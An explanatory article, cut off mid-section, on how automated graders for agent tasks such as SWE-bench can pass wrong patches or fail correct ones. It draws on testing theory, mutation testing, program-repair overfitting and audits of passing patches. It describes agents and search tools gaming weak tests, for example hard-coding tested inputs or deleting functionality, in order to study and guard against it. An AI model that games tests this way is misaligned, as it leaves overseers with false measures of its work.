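# Whether automated graders for agent-completed tasks measure the intended goal

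## How a grader works and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated grader is a program that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. The agent is usually a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It works through many steps and changes something, such as a codebase, a database or a folder of files. The grader inspects the result and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Researchers collect tasks and their graders into benchmarks, and the percentage a developer announces for a new model is normally the share of tasks the grader marked as passed.

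That percentage is the share of tasks where the agent's work met the checks somebody wrote beforehand. Work can pass those checks without giving the person who set the task what they wanted. How reliably a pass predicts that they got it depends on where the checks came from.

### One task, from bug report to verdict

The best-documented graders are those for code repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with 2,294 tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss their code. Other groups have since extended the design to Java, tasks with images and longer tasks (surveyed in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, 2026).

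One of the simplest tasks appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset that software developers had screened for quality. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, filed a report on GitHub, called an "issue", that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable before giving it a value. A developer submitted a fix as a "pull request", a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The pull request also added a line to the project's tests requiring `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` to equal `2*x/(x-1)`, and the maintainers merged both changes.

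Jimenez and colleagues make each task from such a history. The task statement is the text of the issue plus any comments posted before work on the fix began, since later comments might give the solution away. The starting point is a snapshot of the repository, the project's whole codebase, just before the fix. The developers' changes to the code become the reference solution, or "gold patch", and their changes to the test files become the grader's tests. The agent receives the task statement and the snapshot, but not the gold patch or the tests, and has to deliver its own patch, a file that lists which lines to change.

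To find out which tests matter, the benchmark ran each candidate pull request's tests twice, once without the gold patch and once with it. Tests that failed before the patch and passed after it are called "fail-to-pass" tests, and they represent the problem reported in the issue. Tests that passed both times are called "pass-to-pass" tests, and they catch fixes that break something else. Candidates with no fail-to-pass test were excluded. Of about 93,000 pull requests, 11,407 had been merged, were linked to an issue, and changed the tests, and 2,294 of those remained after the test runs.

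Grading a submission then goes like this:

1. Reset the repository to the snapshot.
2. Switch on the software environment for that version of the project and install the project.
3. Add the tests from the pull request.
4. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not apply, try to repair the file's formatting and apply it again.
5. Run the tests and save the log.
6. Read each test's result from the log and compare it with the two lists.

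The submission passes only if every test on both lists passes, and a test that is missing from the log counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the current official service, which runs in containers (sealed copies of the software environment) to make the result repeatable. The service also gives no partial credit, so a half-repaired bug gets the same mark as no patch at all.

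This process can make the verdict look better supported than it is. Jimenez and colleagues report that in the median task, the reference solution changes about 15 lines in a codebase of about 400,000, and a single fail-to-pass test checks the change. Another 51 tests check that older behaviour still works. Those 51 come only from test files that the developers edited in the same pull request, so a patch that breaks a distant part of the project can still pass. The last step, in which a short script parses the test log, can also go wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the script sometimes recorded a line of description as the name of a test.

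### Goal, statement, reference solution, tests

A task like the SymPy one has four definitions of success, which come from different people at different times. The goal is what the person who set the task wanted, presumably a `kernS` that handles any expression of that kind. The task statement is the bug report, which describes one crash. The reference solution is one way to fix that crash. The tests are a few inputs with their expected outputs.

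In a chain, with a loss or an addition possible at every arrow:

goal → task statement → reference solution → tests

| Arrow | What can drop out | What can creep in |
|---|---|---|
| Goal → task statement | The reporter describes one failure and takes it for granted that similar ones count too | The reporter prescribes a particular repair where any repair would do |
| Task statement → reference solution | The developers repair only part of what the issue describes | The developers settle on behaviour that the issue never mentions |
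| Reference solution → tests | The tests try one case where the solution handles several | The tests turn an incidental detail of the solution into a requirement |

In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the test requires details that the task statement does not give. The statement is a user's report that a setting called `copy` had no effect, and it ends with "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers discussed it in the pull request and decided to retire the setting. Their fix shows a warning to anyone who uses `copy`, and the test requires that warning word for word, including the version number in which support will end. An agent that made the setting work would have responded sensibly to the report but failed the test. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent that sees only the report. Arguably, the goal itself was unsettled when the user posted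 the report, because the user did not know whether the behaviour was a bug.

Yu and colleagues open their paper with a case in which the tests missed part of the goal. The task, from an issue in the plotting library seaborn, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The tests only use data with values missing from both. One agent's patch passed even though it throws an error when values are missing only from x, a case the reference solution handles.

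Jimenez and colleagues list only tests that the gold patch passes, so the tests can never require anything that the gold patch lacks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this safeguard for agent tasks in general, because a known solution that passes proves that the task is solvable and the grader is correctly configured. But one passing solution doesn't show whether the grader accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones, and the tests may require every other solution to share the gold patch's idiosyncrasies.

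### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before there were agents to grade. A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which testers call a "test oracle", a term William Howden introduced in 1978. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have no usable oracle, either because none exists or because working out the right answer is too laborious in practice. People often write a program because they don't already know the answer.

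Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey the attempts to get round this and give the problem a formal shape. Let D be a test oracle, a function that takes a record of a program's behaviour, a, and returns true or false. Let G be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody can consult except in trivial cases. Then D is

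- sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever D accepts is right;
- complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that D accepts whatever is right.

In general, the survey notes, a test oracle cannot be both.

For an agent's task, G is the goal and D is the grader. The definition makes D a partial function, which means it is undefined for some behaviour. Similarly, a set of tests doesn't establish whether the agent's code is correct on inputs that nobody tried. A benchmark's grader still has to return a pass or a fail, and the SWE-bench rule treats all untested behaviour as correct.

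In code repair, the developers' fix supplies the expected results. Software testers have long used reference programs this way. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner recalls learning that the oracle was the expected result of a test, and that for automated testing it could be a reference program that generates such results. A reference program is a convenient oracle when there is only one right output, but a bug report usually permits several good repairs, which behave differently where the reporter has no preference.

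### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes work that does not meet the goal, as in the seaborn task. It makes a false rejection when it fails work that does meet the goal, as the scikit-learn test would with any repair that made `copy` work, if that was what the user wanted. A grader is called sound if it never makes a false acceptance and complete if it never makes a false rejection. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses "outcome validity" to mean that the grader returns a positive result if and only if the task succeeded, which rules out both errors. It distinguishes this from "task validity", which holds if success at the task is equivalent to having the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

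A grader that accepts every valid solution can still accept invalid ones. Reviewers hired by OpenAI gave the SymPy test the best possible rating because any valid repair of `kernS` would pass it. But a patch that returned the expected answer for the test's exact string and left the bug in place for all other input would also satisfy the added line. The rating scale covered only whether tests rejected valid solutions, though reviewers could use a free-text field to report tests that were easy to game.

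Reducing one error can also increase the other. More tests catch more wrong patches. To check how well their tests catch faults, testers deliberately add small ones to good code (mutation testing). But each added test may also require an incidental detail of the reference solution, and so reject correct patches that lack it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says perfect tests should fully verify the functionality, ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts. Audits of SWE-bench have found many errors of both kinds.

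Instead of running tests, some graders check the final state of a system, for example by querying a shop's database in a web-shopping benchmark to confirm that the agent placed the order. Model judges are language models that score the work against written criteria. Human reviewers read the work or try it out, which costs the most and often serves as the standard for the other methods.

Any of these graders can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the grading fixed and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the model scored 95%. In another benchmark, the same model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Whether that was a false rejection depends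 on whether the customer's goal or the airline's counts, which the people who set the task have to decide.

The literature often calls these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but the meaning of "positive" varies between sources. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a positive is an answer that the judge calls correct, so a false positive is a false acceptance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers model judges that monitor transaction agents, a positive is a defect found, so a false negative is bad work that the judge misses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also focuses on failures and estimates their rate. OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified uses "false-positive" to mean a good task that the screening discarded.

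### What the errors do to a pass rate

Let c be the share of an agent's work that is truly right, r the false rejection rate (the share of right work that the grader fails) and a the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong work that it passes). The pass rate p collects the right work that gets through and the wrong work that gets through:

p = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

Take c = 0.60, r = 0.10 and a = 0.25. Then p = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. For 100 submissions:

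| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Work is wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Of every 64 patches that pass, 10 are wrong, so someone who installs one has a nearly one in six chance of getting a wrong one. The pass rate of 64% is still close to the true 60%, because the 10 wrong patches that passed roughly offset the 6 correct ones that failed. Comparing only these two totals would make the grader seem decent.

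The formula also shows that grader errors narrow the range of scores. With these error rates, an agent that gets every task wrong scores 25% and a flawless one scores 90%, so a true gap of 10 points between two agents appears as 6.5. The false rejection rate limits the highest score, so further progress near the top of a leaderboard may not show up.

Solving for c gives c = (p − a)/(1 − r − a), a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, it gives (0.64 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.60, the correct value. The correction is unstable when the grader is poor. If r = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 2 percentage points in the measured pass rate moves the estimate of c by 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and adds that applying error rates measured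 on one model's work to another's assumes the grader errs equally often on both.

That assumption looks doubtful for agents. Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, passed 1.96% of the tasks, so unless the tests were also rejecting nearly all of its correct work, they can hardly have accepted more than about 2% of its wrong work. This is partly because Claude 2's mistakes were easy to catch, since over half of its patches did not even apply to the code. The same tests are more likely to accept wrong work from an agent whose patches are nearly right. Suppose one agent does 60% of its work correctly and faces the error rates above, while a second does only 50% correctly but has 45% of its wrong work accepted. The weaker agent scores 67.5% and the stronger one 64%. Correcting for this requires a separate a and r for each agent, which can only be estimated from a sample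 of its work that someone has judged by a better method than the grader.

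## How software testers judge a test suite, and what early program repair showed

The error rates a and r describe a grader's verdicts on one agent's work, so nobody can estimate them until that work exists. A benchmark's makers need to know sooner whether their tests are good enough. Software testers have faced the same problem since the 1970s, because they have to decide when to stop writing tests. They call a stated rule for deciding this a test adequacy criterion.

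Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, write a test adequacy criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, its specification s and a set of tests t. In one version, the function returns true or false, and the tester stops when it returns true. In another, it returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The tester usually has the program and wants to know about it. The makers of a code-repair benchmark have only the reference solution, but the grader will judge programs that other people's agents write later. A high adequacy figure for the reference solution may therefore be weak evidence of how the tests will treat a very different patch.

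### When passing would prove a program correct

Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors, provided that the criterion for choosing them has two properties:

- **Reliability**: all test sets that satisfy the criterion give the same verdict on the program. It passes all of them or fails all of them.
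- **Validity**: if the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

To prove this, suppose a program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion. It then passes every such set, by reliability. If it contained an error, it would fail at least one of those sets, by validity. It passes them all, so it contains no error.

Testing every possible input has both properties, but a function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Criteria that require fewer tests can have one property without the other. "Test the program on the input 0" is reliable for any program that behaves the same way each time, since only one test set satisfies it, but it misses every error that appears only on other inputs. "Test the program on any one input" is valid for errors that a single input can reveal, but the verdict depends on which input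 the tester picks. Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. To know that a criterion has both, a tester has to know a good deal about the errors the program might contain.

No procedure can produce, for every program and specification, a finite list of test inputs on which success proves the program correct. Zhu and colleagues credit this result to William Howden (1976). For any computation M, one can write a program that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has finished and 0 if it has not. If the specification requires 0 for every n, the program is correct exactly when M never finishes. If a procedure could produce the list of test inputs, running the program on them would show whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every M, so no such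 test-generating procedure can exist.

Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that running every statement or every path through a program is usually not enough to make a test reliable. Researchers then stopped searching for ideal criteria and looked for approximations testers could apply. Coverage is the one most programmers know.

### Coverage and its weak link to finding faults

Coverage is the share of a program's elements, such as statements or branches, that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts statements, and line coverage is nearly the same. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` must be tested with its condition both true and false. Path coverage counts whole routes from the program's entry to its exit, and a loop can make the number of routes unlimited. A stricter variant of branch coverage applies to each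 condition inside a compound decision, and an American aviation standard, DO-178B, requires a version of it for the most critical aircraft software.

Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. High coverage is harder to interpret, because a line counts as covered once a test runs it, even if the test doesn't check what the line produced or checks nothing at all.

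In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how strongly a suite's coverage correlates with its ability to find faults. They used five large Java programs, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests. From each program's tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites. For each suite, they recorded three kinds of coverage and the share of small artificial faults it detected.

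They compared coverage with fault detection using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two rank the suites identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, τ for statement coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. But big suites run more code and find more faults, so size alone could produce that agreement. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always dropped, usually to a low or moderate level. For Joda-Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

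The study is limited because its faults were artificial and few of its random suites reached the very high coverage at which some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) also object that sorting suites by size is unrealistic, and they propose a comparison that accounts for size without manipulating it. Their objection has some force for benchmarks, because benchmark makers have no reason to hold size fixed and can write more tests if larger suites find more faults. The study's practical lesson is that a team aiming for 90% coverage can reach it with tests that run most of the code but check little. HSQLDB, a database in the sample, came close to showing this, since its higher-coverage suites detected a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran.

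A typical SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, which may well run every line that the reference solution changes. Coverage of the change would then be 100%, even if the test checked only one example.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing directly measures whether tests detect faults. The tester plants a small fault in a program believed to be correct and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. Tools generate thousands of mutants using a few kinds of simple edits, such as replacing `+` with `-`, changing a constant, reversing a condition or deleting a statement.

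If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have killed it. If every test passes, the mutant survives. Some mutants survive because they are equivalent, meaning that they behave exactly like the original on every input. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from 0 one step at a time and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" alters the text of the program but nothing it does. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so the score leaves it out:

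mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking thousands by hand takes too long, so researchers often guess. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted a mutant as equivalent if the developers' whole test suite failed to kill it, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants from the count. This is tolerable when comparing parts of a suite with one another, but a benchmark that did the same would give its own tests a perfect score, because it would exclude every mutant they failed to kill.

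Why should killing small planted faults show that tests would find real ones? The case rests on two assumptions from the 1970s.

The first, now usually called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, build it into their definition of a good test set. Let f be the function a program should compute, P the program and D a finite set of test inputs. The traditional aim was to find a D such that if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P = f. Budd and colleagues require this only when P is "not pathological", meaning that a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task wrote it. If such a program is wrong, it is close to a correct one, so the tests only have to distinguish the correct program from similar ones, which is a much smaller task than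 distinguishing it from every possible program.

The second assumption is the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) describe in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. It holds that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. Without this assumption, a tester would have to plant every combination of small faults as well as each fault alone.

The reference solution is the natural starting point for a benchmark. The benchmark's makers can generate mutants of it, run the grader on each one and read those that pass. Each passing mutant that isn't equivalent to the reference solution is an example of false acceptance.

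The method does not detect false rejection, though, and can even reward it, because it treats any departure from the reference solution as a fault. In the scikit-learn task, a mutant that changed one word of the warning would fail the test, which would raise the mutation score, even though requiring that exact wording is the test's main flaw. So a benchmark with a high mutation score could still fail a lot of good work.

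### An example with one line of code

Suppose a program must decide whether a customer is an adult, and the reference solution is a single comparison, "age is at least 18". The grader tests it with age 10, which should return no, and age 30, which should return yes. These tests run the only line and produce both outcomes, so line and branch coverage are both 100%.

The table gives each mutant's answer at the two tested ages and at 18, with wrong answers in bold.

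| Program | At 10 | At 30 | At 18 | Result with tests at 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 18 (reference) | no | yes | yes | passes |
| Over 18 | no | yes | **no** | survives |
| Equal to 18 | no | **no** | yes | killed |
| Under 18 | **yes** | **no** | **no** | killed |
| Always true | **yes** | yes | yes | killed |
| Over 17 | no | yes | yes | equivalent |

"Over 17" is equivalent because no whole number lies between 17 and 18, so it doesn't count toward the score. The tests kill three of the other four mutants, for a mutation score of 3/4. The surviving mutant, "over 18", turns away customers who are exactly 18, a mistake programmers do make. Adding a test at 18 kills it and raises the score to 4/4. Coverage was 100% both before and after this test was added, so it did not reveal that the test was missing.

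Whether the "over 17" mutant is equivalent depends on the goal. If the program has to accept fractional ages, the mutant gives the wrong answer for a customer aged 17.5, so it is a real fault that none of the three tests detects. The task statement should specify whether ages can be fractional, but often it won't.

A score of 4/4 also depends on which mutants someone thought to make. The mutant "at least 17" passes all three tests because it returns no for 10 and yes for 18 and 30. Including it lowers the score to 4/5 until someone adds a test at 17. Testers have long known to test both sides of a boundary, which closes this kind of gap.

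Now consider a program that makes no comparison and only looks up the customer's age in a table with three entries: 10 gives no, 18 gives yes and 30 gives yes. It passes every test but has no answer for a customer aged 40. The perfect mutation score didn't rule out this program, because all the mutants were small changes to a correct program and the lookup table isn't close to one. The first assumption fails here. A programmer trying to decide whether customers were adults wouldn't write this table, but something trying only to pass the tests might. More tests would require more entries, but an author who could see the tests could always add them.

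### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

The two assumptions need evidence even for programmers' ordinary mistakes. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test. The first suite missed the bug, and the second had a new or strengthened test that caught it. If real bugs resemble mutants, the second suite should also kill more mutants.

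The second suite killed more mutants in 362 of 480 pairs, or 75%. Part of this was due to coverage, because a new test often runs code that no earlier test had run. The second suite killed more mutants in 94% of the 222 pairs where coverage rose. It also did so in 59% of the other 258 pairs, so mutants often revealed an improvement that coverage could not. The difference was small, however, as a test that caught a real bug without adding coverage killed only two more mutants on average.

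Of the bugs, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand. They judged that better or additional editing rules could have produced a suitable mutant for 32 of them, such as a bug where the program called `indexOf` (find the first match) instead of `lastIndexOf` (find the last). They saw no rule that could produce one for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the bugs. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the fix was to modify or rewrite it. Another was the condition "u times v equals 0", which looks equivalent to "u equals 0 or v equals 0" but gives the wrong answer when u and v are so tiny that the computer rounds their product to 0.

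The large group of wrong algorithms matters most for grading agents. An agent that misreads a bug report may write a well-built fix for the wrong problem, and small edits to the reference solution are unlikely to resemble that fix.

In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 automatically generated suites and found that mutation score correlated, usually moderately or strongly, with the detection of real faults. In four of the five programs it predicted detection significantly better than statement coverage did. They controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) measured the same correlation with suite size held fixed, using 231 real faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each fault they drew 10,000 suites at each of several sizes. Most of the correlations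 lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, and between about 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed.

This looks like the result for coverage, but Papadakis and colleagues also made a comparison more useful to a tester. They compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with all suites of the same size on their chance of detecting the real fault. The top suites were significantly better for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. When they did better, the average improvement was 11% for Java and 46% for C. The correlation can still be weak if most of the benefit comes near the top of the scale and raising a poor score to a middling one achieves little.

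They say the correlation is weak because fewer than 1% of mutants behave much like the real fault, and the rest add noise to the score. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) found a larger, though still small, share. Of 32,002 mutants, about 10% were strongly coupled to one of 144 real faults, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

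The mutation score is therefore weak evidence that a test suite is good, but the list of surviving mutants shows which tests are missing. A score of 80% doesn't mean that the tests would catch 80% of wrong patches. But if the "over 18" mutant survives, a benchmark's makers know that they need a test at exactly 18.

### A search that kept whatever passed

Automatic program repair put the first assumption under pressure well before language models did. GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), repairs C programs by trial and error. Its user supplies the buggy program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that pass. The search then works as follows:

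1. Run the tests and note which statements the failing test executes. These are the suspects.
2. Make many variants of the program by deleting a suspect statement, or by inserting or substituting a statement copied from elsewhere in the program.
3. Run the tests on each variant and score it by how many it passes.
4. Keep the better variants, combine and alter them, and repeat until one passes every test or the time runs out.

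These edits are much like the ones that make mutants. In mutation testing terms, GenProg takes a faulty program and looks for a mutant that survives the tests. The tests are the only part of the search that represents what the program is for.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source programs, for about $8 each in rented computing.

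Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches and patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the bug without doing other damage. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting statements, forcing an `if` to always take the same branch, or making a function return early.

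| Tool | Bugs its developers reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's total shrank in two stages. The drop from 55 to 18 came from errors in the scripts that ran the tests. Some scripts checked only whether the program had exited normally, not what it output, so the grader was flawed even if the tests themselves were adequate. After Qi and colleagues corrected for these errors, the total still fell from 18 to 2, because GenProg's patches for 16 bugs gave the right output on every test but were wrong.

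GenProg ran several searches per bug, and 104 of its 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Removing a feature that misbehaves on one input stops the misbehaviour, and the program then passes the suite unless another test needs the feature to work. Some of the patches introduced security vulnerabilities. Deletion is sometimes the right repair, as it was for at least seven of the 357 bugs that Just and colleagues studied. But Kali, which can only delete functionality, matched the best of its rivals. This is strong evidence that those tests could hardly distinguish whether a patch had repaired a feature or just removed it.

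The more bad patches a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that passes the tests. If a test suite wrongly accepts only 1 in 1,000 bad patches, a search that tries 1,000 of them has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of finding one that passes, assuming their chances are independent. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 candidates are correct, the first patch to pass will probably be wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary submissions is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the tests will be when a search can run them repeatedly.

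Qi and colleagues had to judge correctness by reading patches. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second set of tests instead. They took buggy programs that students had written for six small exercises in an introductory course. Each exercise had two independent test suites, one written by people based on the assignment and one generated by a tool from a reference solution. They had GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) repair a program using tests from one suite, then ran the patched program on the other suite, which a correct patch would also pass.

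The tools were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed, and for programs that already passed most tests, they were as likely to break something as to fix it. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, the term for a statistical model that fits the data used to build it but does badly on new data. Patches were better when the suite that guided the repair had higher coverage. The students' own repairs also overfitted, and did no better than the tools' on tests the students had not used.

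*Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search* (2015), by Ke, Stolee and colleagues, measures the problem and suggests a partial solution. On 778 student bugs, programs repaired by GenProg passed 68.7% of independent tests on average, compared with 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair and 64.2% for AE. Programs repaired by the researchers' own tool, SearchRepair, passed 97.3%. All four tools kept only patches that passed the tests they were given, but SearchRepair differed in drawing its candidates from a collection of code fragments written by people. Such fragments fit the first assumption of mutation testing far better than random edits do.

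Language models learn from code that people wrote, so their patches probably resemble SearchRepair's more than GenProg's, and crude deletions should be less common. But weak tests are least likely to reject patches that are nearly right, and the SWE-ABS project has since found many wrong patches among those that passed SWE-bench Verified. An agent that can run the tests while it works can also search for a patch that passes them, as GenProg did.

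### Letting agents write the tests

Better tests would help in all these cases, and agents are now the cheapest way to write them. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. It pairs 165 open-source command-line programs with detailed specifications, usually of several thousand words each. An agent receives only the specification and must write a complete test suite. The grader first discards any test that the reference program fails, then runs the rest on a set of mutants, 74 per program on average.

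A coding agent made each mutant by altering a program so that it broke one requirement of the specification and, as far as possible, nothing else, whereas mutants are usually made by swapping operators mechanically. For example, the specification for a search tool says that a command accepts several files, and one mutant ignores the second. The benchmark's own tests kill every mutant, so none is equivalent to the original program and a perfect score is possible.

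| Model | Mutation score | Share of its tests that the reference program passes | Share of reference tests passed by a program it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

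The strongest agent's tests killed just over half of the mutants. Misunderstanding the specifications can't explain much of this shortfall, because the programs the agent wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. Uncertainty about the right output can't explain much of it either. When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reference program to consult, the share of its tests that were valid rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

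The suites lacked variety and strictness. Sol tested the search command with only one file, so it missed the fault in handling two. It also wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained. Opus wrote nearly as many as the reference, but some of its checks were loose. One test asked for a completion script for a particular command shell but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so a script for a different shell passed. Combining the suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini raised the share of mutants killed from 54% for Opus alone to 59%. The agents largely missed the same faults, so a benchmark that used one model's tests to check another's work would have many of the same gaps.

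The scores are probably harsher than ordinary mutation scores. Egashira and colleagues selected mutants that few reference tests could kill, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. Another suite might be just as thorough and still miss many of these mutants. An early method of making the mutants exaggerated this problem because the agents sometimes copied exact values from a reference test into a mutant, which then misbehaved only for those values. The researchers told the agents to change the underlying logic instead and removed the remaining cases. They also caution that the mutants may not reflect the mix of faults in real software.

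In another respect the conditions were generous, because the specifications came from the reference tests and covered every behaviour those tests check. When Egashira and colleagues replaced these specifications with the developers' own documentation on 30 programs, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The bug reports used in code-repair benchmarks omit far more than documentation does.

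## SWE-bench Verified: wrong fixes that pass

OpenAI's screening for SWE-bench Verified focused on tests that reject valid solutions, and several groups have since tried to measure what share of passing patches are wrong. Their estimates mostly fall between 11% and 22%, but the groups studied different agents and used different methods to decide whether a patch was wrong.

### Reading the patches

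In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches from SWE-agent running on GPT-4, which then led the SWE-bench leaderboard and had passed 251 of the full benchmark's 2,294 tasks. Three of the researchers independently compared each passing patch with the reference solution, then discussed their disagreements. They attributed 78 of the passes (31.08%) to weak tests. Of these patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference solution. A separate problem affected another 82 passes, where the issue or its comments contained the solution.

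The 31.08% applies to the full benchmark, before OpenAI's screening. The same agent passed 112 tasks in Verified. The researchers judged 14 of the passing patches incorrect and 11 incomplete, or 22.3% in total.

One of Aleithan and colleagues' examples shows how easily someone can misjudge a patch by reading it. The issue asked for Django's `OrderedSet` to support Python's `reversed` function. As they describe it, the reference solution reverses the set's underlying dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, so the two give entirely different output. But reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so two patches that fit this description would give the same output. Running both on one small set would have shown whether their output differed.

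### Running the patch against the developers' fix

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had submitted for SWE-bench Verified.

The official grader runs only the test files that the developers edited along with the fix, so Wang and colleagues first ran the project's other test files too, ignoring tests of code formatting. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference solution passes. In one Django task, the agent's patch encoded session data in a way that the project's decoding function couldn't read, and the test that would have caught this was in a file the developers hadn't edited. These errors are among the easiest to prove because the project's developers wrote the tests long before anyone used them to grade agents.

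To look for errors that no existing test would catch, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It uses differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and looking for a difference:

1. Trace which functions the existing tests call on the way to the changed code.
2. For up to ten of these functions, show a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other.
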